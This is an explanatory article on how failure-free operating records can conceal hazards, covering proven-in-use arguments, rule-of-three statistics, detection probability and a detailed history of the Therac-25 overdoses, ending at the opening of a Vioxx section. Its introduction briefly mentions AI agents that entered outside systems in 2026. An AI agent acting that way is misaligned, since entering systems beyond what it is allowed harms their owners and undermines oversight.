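# Cases where a clean operating record hid a technological hazard

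## What a clean operating record shows and what it leaves out

A clean operating record is a period of use in which nobody has recorded a serious failure of a product, whether or not one has happened. Engineers, regulators, doctors and buyers often rely on such records, usually with good reason. A kettle that millions of households have used for ten years without a reported fire is probably safe. But a hazard, meaning a property of a product or system that can cause serious harm under some conditions, can be present throughout a clean record. This happened with the Therac-25 radiation machine, the painkiller Vioxx, the alarm software behind the 2003 blackout in North America and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. Three AI cases raise the question of whether a clean record hid a hazard: a hospital alert for sepsis, Tesla's Autopilot, and the AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by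 using software tools) that entered outside systems in 2026.

The value of a clean record depends mostly on exposure and detection probability. Exposure is the amount of use behind the record, in hours, flights, patients or tasks. Detection probability is the chance that somebody notices a failure, traces it to its true cause and records it. People tend to ask about exposure but overlook detection probability.

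### The proven-in-use argument

Safety engineers formalize the everyday inference from a clean record to safety as a proven-in-use argument, the claim that a component is safe enough because it has operated long enough without dangerous failure. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, a post to a system safety mailing list, recalled assessing one for the US nuclear regulator between 2008 and 2010. A company and its partner wanted to put their software into new power reactors, arguing that it had run for four or five decades without failing.

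IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic and software systems that perform safety functions, normally expects developers to follow particular methods for keeping design errors out. An old sensor or a purchased operating system may not have been developed that way, so the standard lets its user offer operating history instead. *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware…*, a help page from the automation company Omron, reprints the commission's explanation of the terms. The most relevant terms require that the earlier conditions of use be the same as the new ones or "sufficiently close", that there be enough exposure to support the claimed failure rate statistically, and that failure data be collected adequately. Where the new conditions differ in any way, the user must also show, by analysis and testing, that undiscovered design faults are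 improbable enough.

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls these terms "very demanding". At a minimum, the user needs a formal system for gathering reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, a record of device hours in use, a clearly comparable application and the revision history of the device's firmware (its built-in software). A company that has simply had no complaints may have none of this. The standard grades safety functions from safety integrity level 1 to level 4, and dangerous failures must be rarer at each higher level. For software, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a specification on reusing existing software, allows proven-in-use claims only at levels 1 and 2.

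### The rule of three

What counts as enough exposure is a question with a short answer. Suppose a product fails on any one use with probability $p$, and $n$ independent uses have passed without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely the run, so one can ask how large $p$ would have to be for the run to have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

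Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, and therefore

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, $n$ uses without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. After 10,000 such uses, the bound is 3 in 10,000, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability of at least 95%. For 99% confidence, the bound is $4.6/n$. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the same two multipliers for hours of continuous operation. Showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in a million hours takes three million hours without a failure, equivalent to running about 340 machines for one year.

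The calculation rests on three assumptions, and each can fail without anybody noticing.

The system must stay the same, since $p$ has to be a single number throughout. A repair breaks this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, that the resulting loss of reliability has no upper limit, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long run without failure. (Owners of AI applications may not even control when the system changes, because, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe, outside suppliers can update the underlying model.)

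The conditions must stay the same too. Ladkin and Littlewood are stricter about this than the standard and require the mix of inputs in future use to be identical to the mix in the record. In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode in which it no longer does its safety job. The maker sensibly leaves this mode out of the operating history as irrelevant to normal use. A customer then installs the software where conditions match the history except that the combination occasionally occurs, and each time it does, the software fails. In another example, a developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the program had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

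Finally, the uses must be independent. Ten thousand treatments by one team with one set of habits are closer to a few treatments repeated many times, so the correct $n$ for the formula is smaller than the number of treatments in the logbook.

### The correction for failures that nobody records

Ladkin and Littlewood also require perfect failure detection, a condition that ordinary products hardly ever meet. People must have observed and recorded every failure, including any that another failure masked, because the formula applies to all real failures and a record contains only the ones that people caught.

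The repair to the formula is simple. Let $d$ be the detection probability. A single use now adds a failure to the record with probability $pd$, the chance of a clean record after $n$ uses is $(1-pd)^n$, and the same steps as before give

$$p \approx \frac{3}{nd}.$$

With 10,000 uses and no recorded failure, the bound moves like this (the numbers are invented):

| Share of failures that reach the record ($d$) | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that may really have happened |
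|---|---|---|
| All | 3 in 10,000 | about 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 in 1,000 | about 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 10 | about 3,000 |

The detection probability $d$ can be as low as one in a hundred even if no single step looks scandalous. Suppose users notice half of all failures and correctly trace a fifth of those to the product, and a tenth of these diagnoses reach whoever keeps the record. Then $d$ is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.01$.

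A clean record constrains only the product $pd$, where $p$ is the probability that a use produces a failure and $d$ is the probability that a failure is noticed and reported. A safe product with alert users and a dangerous one with inattentive users can therefore have the same clean record. Going from 10,000 clean uses to 20,000 halves the upper bound on $pd$ but leaves the split between $p$ and $d$ as uncertain as before. Evidence about $d$ has to come from elsewhere, such as an audit that searches a sample of uses for failures afresh, or a test that plants known failures and counts how many are reported. Detection also varies between failures of the same product. Hardly anyone overlooks an airliner crash, so a record without crashes is good evidence about crashes. It is much weaker evidence about a fault that a crew corrected in flight and forgot to write down.

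### Why very low failure rates cannot be shown by use or testing alone

Even with perfect detection, the operating time needed to show that a system is safe enough becomes impractical when its failure could kill many people. The most quoted figure for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, supporting the figure takes three billion hours without failure, which would take those 1,000 aircraft a thousand years if each flew 3,000 hours a year.

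Littlewood and Strigini reached the same place by a Bayesian route, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, they show that after $t_0$ hours without a failure the probability of surviving a further $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

Without strong prior belief in a system's reliability, a thousand hours of failure-free operation support only an even chance of another thousand. Claiming an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require observing a billion first. Strong prior belief can justify a larger claim, but the claim then rests mainly on that belief rather than on the operating record. For example, an assessor who claims an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must essentially have believed in the million at the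 outset.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see a failure in a system required to have a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours, they wrote in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. With one copy on test, the expected wait is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it is 114 years, and they thought budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies because the systems are so expensive. One failure is also too few for a good estimate, and waiting for three with 10,000 copies takes 342 years.

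Fixing bugs as they are found does not make the target failure rate practical to reach through testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment with six programs, in which the failure rate fell as each bug was removed. They estimated that reaching the target would require removing nine bugs from the best program and dozens from some of the others, and that finding the last bug alone would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. In general, frequent faults show up early and get fixed, so the remaining faults are rarer and each takes longer to find than the last.

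The two papers leave room for exceptions. The airliner case is hopeless because the software handles perhaps ten inputs every second, and it could fail on any of them. Butler and Finelli calculate that a function called once a day, which testers can exercise in a tenth of a second, needs only about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical everywhere, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where such measurement is possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. After two decades they still stood by their basic message, but they granted that cheap computing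 had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment can be trusted to recognise a wrong answer, which is the problem of detection probability again, now in the laboratory.

### Three ways a record stays clean while the hazard is real

A record can be clean because the trigger has not yet occurred, because harm occurred but nobody connected it with the product, or because people did connect it but nobody acted on their reports. The seven cases are grouped by these explanations, and a case may need more than one.

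A trigger is the particular combination of conditions that turns a hazard into harm. Until it occurs there is nothing to detect, so even flawless reporting gives a clean record. Software is especially prone to this. A bridge under too much load may sag or crack before it breaks, but software failures, as Littlewood and Strigini note, come from specific and non-obvious combinations of events, with no rising stress to watch. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in every 5,000 years of running. One installation would probably never meet a given fault of this kind, while 5,000 installations would meet it about once a year. A program can contain many such faults, and one with a hundred would fail about once every fifty years on each machine. More exposure helps reveal these faults, provided that it includes the conditions that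 trigger them.

More exposure helps much less when harm has already happened and people have blamed something else. Deciding what caused an observed harm is called attribution, and it is hardest when the harm has a high background rate, meaning that it often occurs without the product. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an illness strikes 100 people in every 10,000 over some period, and a product raises that to 150. Because the illness has other familiar causes, a doctor cannot tell by examining a patient whether that case is one of the extra 50. The record of harms due to the product can therefore stay at zero while it injures one user in 200. The excess appears only when somebody compares users with similar people who did not use the product. Failures of omission are even harder to catch, because a warning that never sounded leaves no event to log.

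In the remaining situation, somebody noticed the problem and may even have got the cause right, but the report was not passed on. Suppose that twenty hospitals each use a machine 500 times and each see one malfunction. A single malfunction in 500 uses is easy to dismiss, and a hospital that asks around informally may hear that nobody else has had trouble. Pooling means combining reports or trial results from separate places so that a pattern can show. Here it would show 20 malfunctions in 10,000 uses, a failure rate of 1 in 500. Precursors, which are earlier events with the same cause as a later accident but a milder outcome, are especially easy to lose in this way because nobody was badly hurt, so nobody may feel obliged to send the report any further.

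## Therac-25: radiation overdoses the manufacturer called impossible, 1985–1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, installed five in the United States and six in Canada. They entered use in 1983 and ran for about two years apparently without incident. The East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients on its machine before its first serious accident, in March 1986. Therac-25s elsewhere had already given three patients massive overdoses, and the total reached six by January 1987. Three of the six patients died from complications of the overdose, including one who was already terminally ill.

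No official body investigated the accidents as a whole. Most of what outsiders know comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which reconstructs them from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about AECL's software development or management, so they had to infer much about how the company worked.

The Therac-25's early record was probably accurate, but it was weak evidence of safety. The software had been used successfully tens of thousands of times before the first overdose, according to *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's textbook on system safety. By the rule of three, even 30,000 treatments without an overdose would be consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 10,000, or about six in the next 60,000 treatments. From June 1985 the record was also wrong, because patients were being injured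 and almost nobody connected their injuries with the machine.

### A machine whose safety depended on its software

A medical accelerator fires a beam of electrons at a tumor. Electrons reach only shallow tissue, so for deeper tumors the machine converts the beam into X-rays with a target. In X-ray mode, a cone-shaped filter evens out the radiation and absorbs much of it, so the electron current has to be about 100 times stronger than in electron mode. In electron mode, magnets sweep the beam from side to side to spread it to a safe concentration. On the Therac-25, a turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. A third position, called field light, held a mirror used only for aiming, and the beam was not supposed to come on there. The basic hazard was that a strong beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

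AECL had built two earlier accelerators, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. For both, the partners added a computer to an older machine that could run without one. The Therac-20 kept its separate circuits for monitoring the beam and its mechanical interlocks, which stop the beam from starting when something is out of place. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and left out much of this hardware, relying on software to do the checks instead.

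One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code, and AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20. The software had little documentation. When users later asked about testing, AECL's quality assurance manager said the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even with no failures, 2,700 hours would support a claim of no better than one failure in 900 hours.

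In March 1983, as part of its safety analysis, AECL drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the smaller failures that could combine to cause an accident. The analysts gave "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of $4 \times 10^{-9}$, or 1 in 250 million, and "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of $10^{-11}$. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either figure. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They attributed computer errors to faulty parts or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The figures therefore seem to describe how often the computer's hardware would fail, which had little to do with the accidents.

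### Why operators had learned to press "proceed"

The operator of a Therac-25 sat at a terminal outside a shielded treatment room. When the machine detected a problem, it stopped in one of two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset, while a "treatment pause" kept all the settings and let the operator resume by pressing the P key, for "proceed". The operator could do this up to five times before the machine forced a reset.

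The Therac-25 paused routinely. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to doses that were too low. The messages were often just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. Usually a technician fixed something or the hospital physicist realigned the machine, and nobody was harmed. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions. Her instructors had also told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms", which she took to mean that it was virtually impossible to overdose a patient.

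Operators had a warning on the screen during most of the accidents, but it looked like the earlier warnings that had meant nothing, and pressing P to proceed could deliver another overdose.

### Marietta and Hamilton, summer 1985

The first known overdose took place on 3 June 1985 at the Kennestone oncology center in Marietta, Georgia. A 61-year-old woman who had undergone surgery for breast cancer came for an electron treatment near her collarbone. When the machine turned on, she felt a "tremendous force of heat", and she told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said this was not possible. Her skin felt warm but showed no marks.

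The area soon reddened and swelled, and her shoulder locked. Her oncologist first attributed the redness to her disease or a normal treatment reaction, and her doctors continued her Therac-25 treatments. About two weeks after the overdose, Tim Still, the hospital physicist, noticed a matching red patch on her back, as though the burn had gone through her body. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of people exposed. The center's director of radiation oncology said his staff were confused because they had never seen an overtreatment of that size. They also had no printed record of the settings because the printout feature was off. The woman eventually lost her breast and the use of her arm.

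Still had phoned AECL to ask whether the Therac-25 could run in electron mode without the scanning that spreads the beam. Three days later AECL's engineers called back and said it could not. It is unclear when the company learned that a patient was injured. AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that it had first heard of the case when her lawsuit arrived in March 1986, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions". Still said the hospital told AECL about the suit informally and that official notice followed in November 1985. Nobody at AECL investigated at the time.

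On 26 July 1985, seven weeks after the Marietta overdose, a 40-year-old woman came to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, for her 24th treatment for cervical cancer. The machine shut down after five seconds with the message "H-tilt", and the display showed "no dose" and a treatment pause. The operator pressed P to proceed, and the machine paused again. This happened on each retry until the fifth pause, when the machine suspended treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. The woman described an "electric tingling shock" in her hip. When she came back three days later with burning, pain and swelling, the staff suspected an overdose and stopped using the machine. This was the only early case in which hospital staff quickly made the right diagnosis. She died of her cancer that November, but the autopsy found that, had she lived, she would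 have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation. An AECL technician estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

AECL sent an engineer, who could not reproduce the failure. The company suspected a fault in one of the three switches that told the computer where the turntable was. It found that one bad signal from these switches could make the position ambiguous, and that a locking pin could engage with the turntable far out of place. AECL corrected both weaknesses. But the quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the switch were "inconclusive", and in its final report to the FDA the company conceded that it could not be firm about the exact cause.

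AECL nevertheless told hospitals that its analysis of the hazard rate showed "an improvement over the old system by at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner suspect that the company multiplied the failure probability of a switch by those of the other interlocks. Such a calculation depends on having found the right cause and does not account for software errors.

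The clinic's consultant recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position without the computer, and Canada's federal radiation protection bureau asked AECL for one in November 1985. The bureau also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to cause a suspend instead of a pause, so that operators could no longer press P to continue. AECL did not install the device, and it kept the P option but cut the number of retries from five to three. In January 1986 the clinic's lawyer wrote that there had been four incidents with the turntable at Hamilton and asked for the device again. The bureau's demands were still pending when the accidents in Tyler changed priorities.

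### Yakima and the letter of 24 February 1986

In December 1985 a woman being treated at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed a patch of red, parallel stripes on her right hip. The hospital's Therac-25 had received the new switch arrangement in September. Her treatments continued until 6 January because the staff did not decide that the reaction was abnormal until January or February.

The hospital staff looked for an explanation. The slotted trays that held shielding blocks could have made the stripes, but the hospital had already thrown the trays away. Chemotherapy would not have produced stripes and would have affected other treated areas too. When the staff learned that the patient slept with a heating pad, they X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the pattern. They then asked AECL, by letter and by phone.

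On 24 February 1986 AECL's technical support supervisor replied that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25" or by any operator error. He gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage to this or other patients". According to Leveson, the company did not investigate. But AECL had sent an engineer to Hamilton seven months earlier after a suspected overdose there, and it had received Still's question from Marietta.

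The hospital recorded "cause unknown". Its physicist explained a year later that the staff had not believed an overdose was possible because of the claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude, which he worked out as 10,000,000 percent. They had therefore ruled out the correct cause while examining a radiation injury. By early 1987 the patient had a chronic ulcer and dead tissue under the skin and was in constant pain. Surgery and skin grafts relieved her symptoms.

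### Tyler, spring 1986

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. The operator, who was experienced and typed fast, entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip since most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times to keep the other values, and turned on the beam. The machine paused the treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54". The dose display showed 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, and she pressed P to continue the treatment.

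The patient had felt something like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back, and had heard a buzz. After eight earlier treatments he knew this was wrong, and he was getting up to look for help when the second dose came. It felt as if his hand were leaving his body. The operator could neither see nor hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She learned of the trouble when he pounded on the door. A doctor saw intense reddening and suspected an electric shock. The physicist, Fritz Hager, checked the machine's calibration and found it normal, and the center treated patients on it for the rest of the day. Later simulations suggested the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, in less than a second, over an area about a centimeter across. He became paralyzed and died five months later.

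Two AECL engineers spent a day on the machine without reproducing Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Hager says he asked about other reports of overexposure, and that AECL personnel, including the quality assurance manager, told him they knew of none. Leveson and Turner call this odd, because AECL knew about Hamilton and Yakima and, by its own account, learned of the Georgia lawsuit around this time. The engineers suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found no grounding problem and no sign that the machine could give a shock. After this ruled out the only other explanation, the center put the machine back into use on 7 April.

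Four days later the same operator prepared another man for an electron treatment for skin cancer on his face. She made the same correction, from X-ray to electron, and the machine stopped with Malfunction 54. Through the intercom, now repaired, she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning. He had seen a flash, heard a sound like frying eggs and felt "fire" on the side of his face. He died on 1 May from radiation damage to his brain.

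Hager took the machine out of service at once and told AECL. He and the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, then repeated the sequence until Malfunction 54 came up. The error appeared only if the operator made the correction quickly, and Hager needed practice before he could produce it at will. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error, Hager told him to type faster, and the company could then produce it too.

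This was the turning point, and luck played a large part in it. Both accidents happened at the same hospital in Tyler, three weeks apart, with the same operator and the same error code. If the second patient had been in another city, the staff there would have started from nothing, as the Tyler staff had after the first accident.

### How an edit within eight seconds caused an overdose

The program ran several tasks at once, which communicated through shared memory. Leveson and Turner base their explanation of overdoses like those in Tyler on the description AECL gave the FDA, which they say leaves some questions unanswered.

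1. The operator types the prescription, including the mistaken "x", and reaches the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stores the mode and energy and sets a flag meaning that data entry is complete.
2. The setup task reads the stored mode and looks up the matching beam settings, in this case those for X-rays. It then begins to set the magnets that bend the beam, which takes about 8 seconds.
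3. Within those 8 seconds the operator moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line. The screen now shows "e". A separate task reads the new value and turns the turntable to the electron position.
4. The setup task is meant to watch for edits while it waits for the magnets. But it watches only while a certain marker is set, and it clears the marker after the first of several waits. It misses any edit after that.
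5. When the magnets are ready, the setup task checks the flag for completed data entry. The flag shows only that the cursor has been to the command line, even if it has since left, so the program moves on and never rereads the mode.

The turntable was then in position for electrons while the beam was still set for X-rays, with a current that might be 100 times too strong. The software seems not to have checked that the two matched. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of several tasks reaches the shared data first.

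The fault also violates the rule of three's assumption that the chance of failure stays constant. An operator still learning the keyboard would seldom finish a correction within eight seconds, but with practice she would do so regularly. Part of the clean record therefore came from operators who were too slow to trigger the fault, and it offered little reassurance about what would happen as they got faster.

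The machine could not detect the overdose because the same event saturated its dose monitors. These were ion chambers, which measure radiation by the electrical charge it frees as it passes through. The concentrated beam produced far more charge than they could handle, so their signal corresponded to a low dose and the operator's screen showed 6 units. A reading so far below the prescription gave an operator good reason to continue the treatment. Hager's instrument also saturated when he first tried to measure the overdose. It read about 804 rads, but after he extended its range, he found that the true figure was above 4,000. AECL measured 25,000.

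AECL's first remedy was a letter, sent on 15 April 1986, telling users to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape the switch open so that nobody could edit with it. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and that its tone suggested inconvenience to operators mattered more than disabling the key. On 2 May, the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective and demanded a plan of correction.

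AECL may have had an earlier hint. Its quality control manager testified that a "cursor up" problem had appeared in the machine's service mode at the Marietta center and one other clinic in early 1985, and again that summer. Both times the company thought it had fixed the software. Nobody can now establish whether this was the same fault.

### The blown fuses in Chicago

Word of the accidents passed informally among hospital physicists. Frank Borger, at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy center, wondered whether his Therac-20 could have the same problem. At first he could not reproduce it, but then he thought about the fuses.

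The center used its Therac-20 to teach students, and each new class since the center acquired it had blown fuses and tripped breakers. The machine might shut down three times in a week and then run without trouble for months. New students make many kinds of mistakes and correct them in what Borger called "creative" ways. Borger experimented and found that the blown fuses were associated with certain sequences of edits, and that the cause was the same software bug as in Tyler. He told the FDA, which notified other Therac-20 users.

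The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on when the settings conflicted, so a fuse blew and the patient was safe. The Therac-25 had no such circuit. The error that killed two men in Tyler had been blowing fuses on a Therac-20 in Chicago for years, and people had replaced them without investigating the cause.

The blown fuses were a clear early warning, and they show why the Therac-20's safe history was no evidence that its code was safe. The software and the protective circuits had produced that record together, and AECL carried over some of the code to the Therac-25 without the circuits. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared routines until the bug turned up in both. Accident-free operation of the Therac-20 could not have revealed that the code depended on the circuits for safety, but investigating the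 fuses might have.

### Yakima again, and a counter that returned to zero

On 17 January 1987, while AECL and the FDA were still negotiating over the corrections, a second patient was overdosed in Yakima. <br>

The patient was due to receive 86 rads in all, including two small exposures to check his position on film. After the film exposures, the operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have returned it to the treatment position. The console showed "beam ready". The operator turned on the beam but saw no dose on the display, and after five or six seconds the machine paused. He pressed P to resume, but the machine paused again. Over the intercom, he heard the patient say something he could not make out. The patient reported a burning feeling in his chest. The console still showed only the 7 rads from the films.

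Four days later the redness on his chest had taken on a striped pattern. It looked like the burn from a year earlier, which the staff now suspected the Therac-25 had also caused. AECL's engineers again found the machine working perfectly and could not reproduce the fault. But the operator had left the film under the patient by mistake. The hospital physicist exposed fresh film with the turntable in the field-light position, and the two films appeared to match. After a week of checking hardware, AECL examined the software and found a different fault from the one in Tyler.

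While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, it ran a routine called Set-Up Test several hundred times. Each pass added one to a counter, and another part of the program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter occupied a single byte, which can hold values only from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to 0 and the program skipped the check. If the operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, the program allowed the treatment to go ahead with the turntable still in the field-light position. The beam came on at full energy, with no target in its path and no scanning to spread it.

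The display showed no dose for a simpler reason than in Tyler. AECL had put no ion chamber in the field-light position because the beam was not supposed to come on there. The patient probably received between 8,000 and 10,000 rads from the two attempts, and he died in April. AECL repaired the software by setting the counter to a fixed number on each pass instead of adding one. Before the repair, a tester who tried the sequence a few times would almost certainly have seen the check work.

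An AECL quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this accident. AECL had not installed them in the nine months since Tyler. Unlike the earlier overdoses, this one happened after everyone concerned knew that the Therac-25 could kill.

The causes of the first three overdoses, in Marietta, Hamilton and Yakima, remain uncertain. Edward Miller of the FDA thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the second Yakima accident, and the "no dose" display and repeated pauses are consistent with that. Leveson and Turner think a software error is a more likely cause of the Hamilton accident than the faulty switch, but they say nobody can determine which of the known errors, if any, caused the three injuries.

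### Who had to report what, and to whom

In 1985, US rules required manufacturers and importers of medical devices to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could lead to them, but did not require hospitals to tell anyone. The FDA apparently learned of the Marietta injury only after the accidents in Tyler, which it first heard about from the Texas health department. Other users did not know about the Marietta injury, and most of what they learned later came from talking to each other.

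AECL reported the Hamilton overdose to the FDA, but the report achieved little. The FDA's record gave a broken switch as the cause, and the agency classed the resulting recall as one where serious harm was unlikely or the effects were temporary. On 1 August 1985, AECL wrote to four American users, instructing them to check the turntable by eye, but did not mention that a patient had been injured.

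Approval before sale had not offered much protection either. The FDA required only that AECL show the Therac-25 to be substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, so a new machine could in effect be approved on the clean record of an old one. Bowsher (1989) said in *Medical Devices*, his testimony to Congress as head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, that 94% of devices took this route. He objected that many of the older devices had never been tested themselves.

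Bowsher also told Congress that the FDA had known of fewer than 1% of the device problems that occurred in hospitals. The figure comes from a survey for GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986), in which auditors asked a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about their most significant problems with ten kinds of device in 1984. Hospitals had reported only about half of the problems to anyone outside the hospital, mostly to manufacturers or distributors, and 83% of those reports were oral. They were less likely to report a problem outside the hospital if it had injured a patient.

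The 1% estimate covers ten devices, which may not have included a radiation accelerator, and many of the problems were minor. It also describes 1984, and the rule requiring manufacturers to report took effect only that December. Afterwards, Bowsher said, the FDA went from about 2,500 reports a year to about 18,000. But hospitals still had no duty to tell the manufacturers, and only about a quarter of the manufacturers from whom the FDA expected reports filed any in a given year. If the 1% is taken at face value as a detection probability, the FDA heard of only one problem in a hundred, so a clean file was weak evidence that a device had no problems.

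In 1990, Congress also required hospitals to report device problems. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that manufacturers' reports had risen almost fourfold from the late 1980s to the early 1990s. It also found that the system still gave no early warning, because the FDA did not systematically ensure that the problems were dealt with promptly.

Therac-25 users formed their own group in 1986 to pool information, and at its first meeting they complained about how little reached them. The representative of AECL, the manufacturer, replied that the company did not wish to spread rumors. One clinic had already added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment on the machine. In March, users, regulators and AECL met, reviewed all six accidents and agreed on a list of changes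 in a day. The final plan, that July, included a separate hardware circuit to shut the beam off after one excessive pulse, and an independent turntable sensor of the kind the Hamilton consultant had recommended nearly two years before.

In the new safety analysis that accompanied the corrections, AECL still relied on the past performance of the Therac-25 software, using it to justify a single generic failure rate for every software error.

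### What had changed by 2017

Three decades later, *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) revisited the factors that contributed to the accidents and found little improvement. Companies still replaced hardware backups with software and assumed that code was safe in a new machine because it had run safely in an old one. Patients still received radiation overdoses from other machines, and the blame often fell on operators who could not see or respond to an error message. Leveson thought the FDA handled the Therac-25 impressively once it understood the accidents, but that its later follow-through was weak and emphasized reporting accidents more than preventing them.

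The Therac-25 kept only a limited log of its own actions because its computer had so little memory. Logging had become common by 2017, which was an improvement, but Leveson saw a new difficulty in the volume of the logs. In aviation, for example, companies collected so much data that they had trouble seeing a problem in it until something serious had happened.

She criticized numerical risk estimates most harshly. She wrote that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, somebody had used such an estimate to persuade decision makers that the accident could not occur. Her sample consists entirely of systems that failed, so it cannot show how often similar estimates turned out to be right. The evidence from Yakima is more direct, because the hospital's own physicist recorded that the staff had abandoned the correct diagnosis because of a number.

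She offered SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, as an alternative. It bases decisions only on verifiable evidence and excludes probabilities of future events. The Navy lost about one submarine every three years before it set up the program in 1963, and in the next 54 years it lost none that the program covered. This clean record is much stronger evidence than AECL's, because at the old rate the Navy would have lost about 18 submarines in that time, and any loss would have been noticed. However, the Navy made other improvements after 1963, and this comparison can't separate their effect from that of the rule about evidence.

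## Vioxx: heart attacks that looked like ordinary heart attacks, 1999–2004

The painkiller Vioxx raised people's risk of a heart attack, and the heart attacks it caused looked like any others. By contrast, the Therac-25 caused burns that no normal treatment would have, which eventually led physicists to the machine. The American company Merck sold Vioxx from 1999 until it withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, by which time an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

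### A painkiller meant to spare the stomach

Vioxx was the brand name of rofecoxib, a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID) like ibuprofen and naproxen. NSAIDs relieve pain and swelling by blocking an enzyme that has two forms. COX-2 appears in inflamed tissue and helps cause the inflammation. COX-1 is always active and, among other things, helps protect the stomach lining. Older NSAIDs block both forms, so they can cause ulcers and bleeding. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) quoted an estimate that each year these complications put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital and killed 16,500.

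Rofecoxib acted selectively on COX-2 and was meant to relieve pain as well as the older drugs while doing less damage to the stomach. The FDA approved it on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, a history of drug-safety monitoring. Sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003.

### What one doctor could have seen

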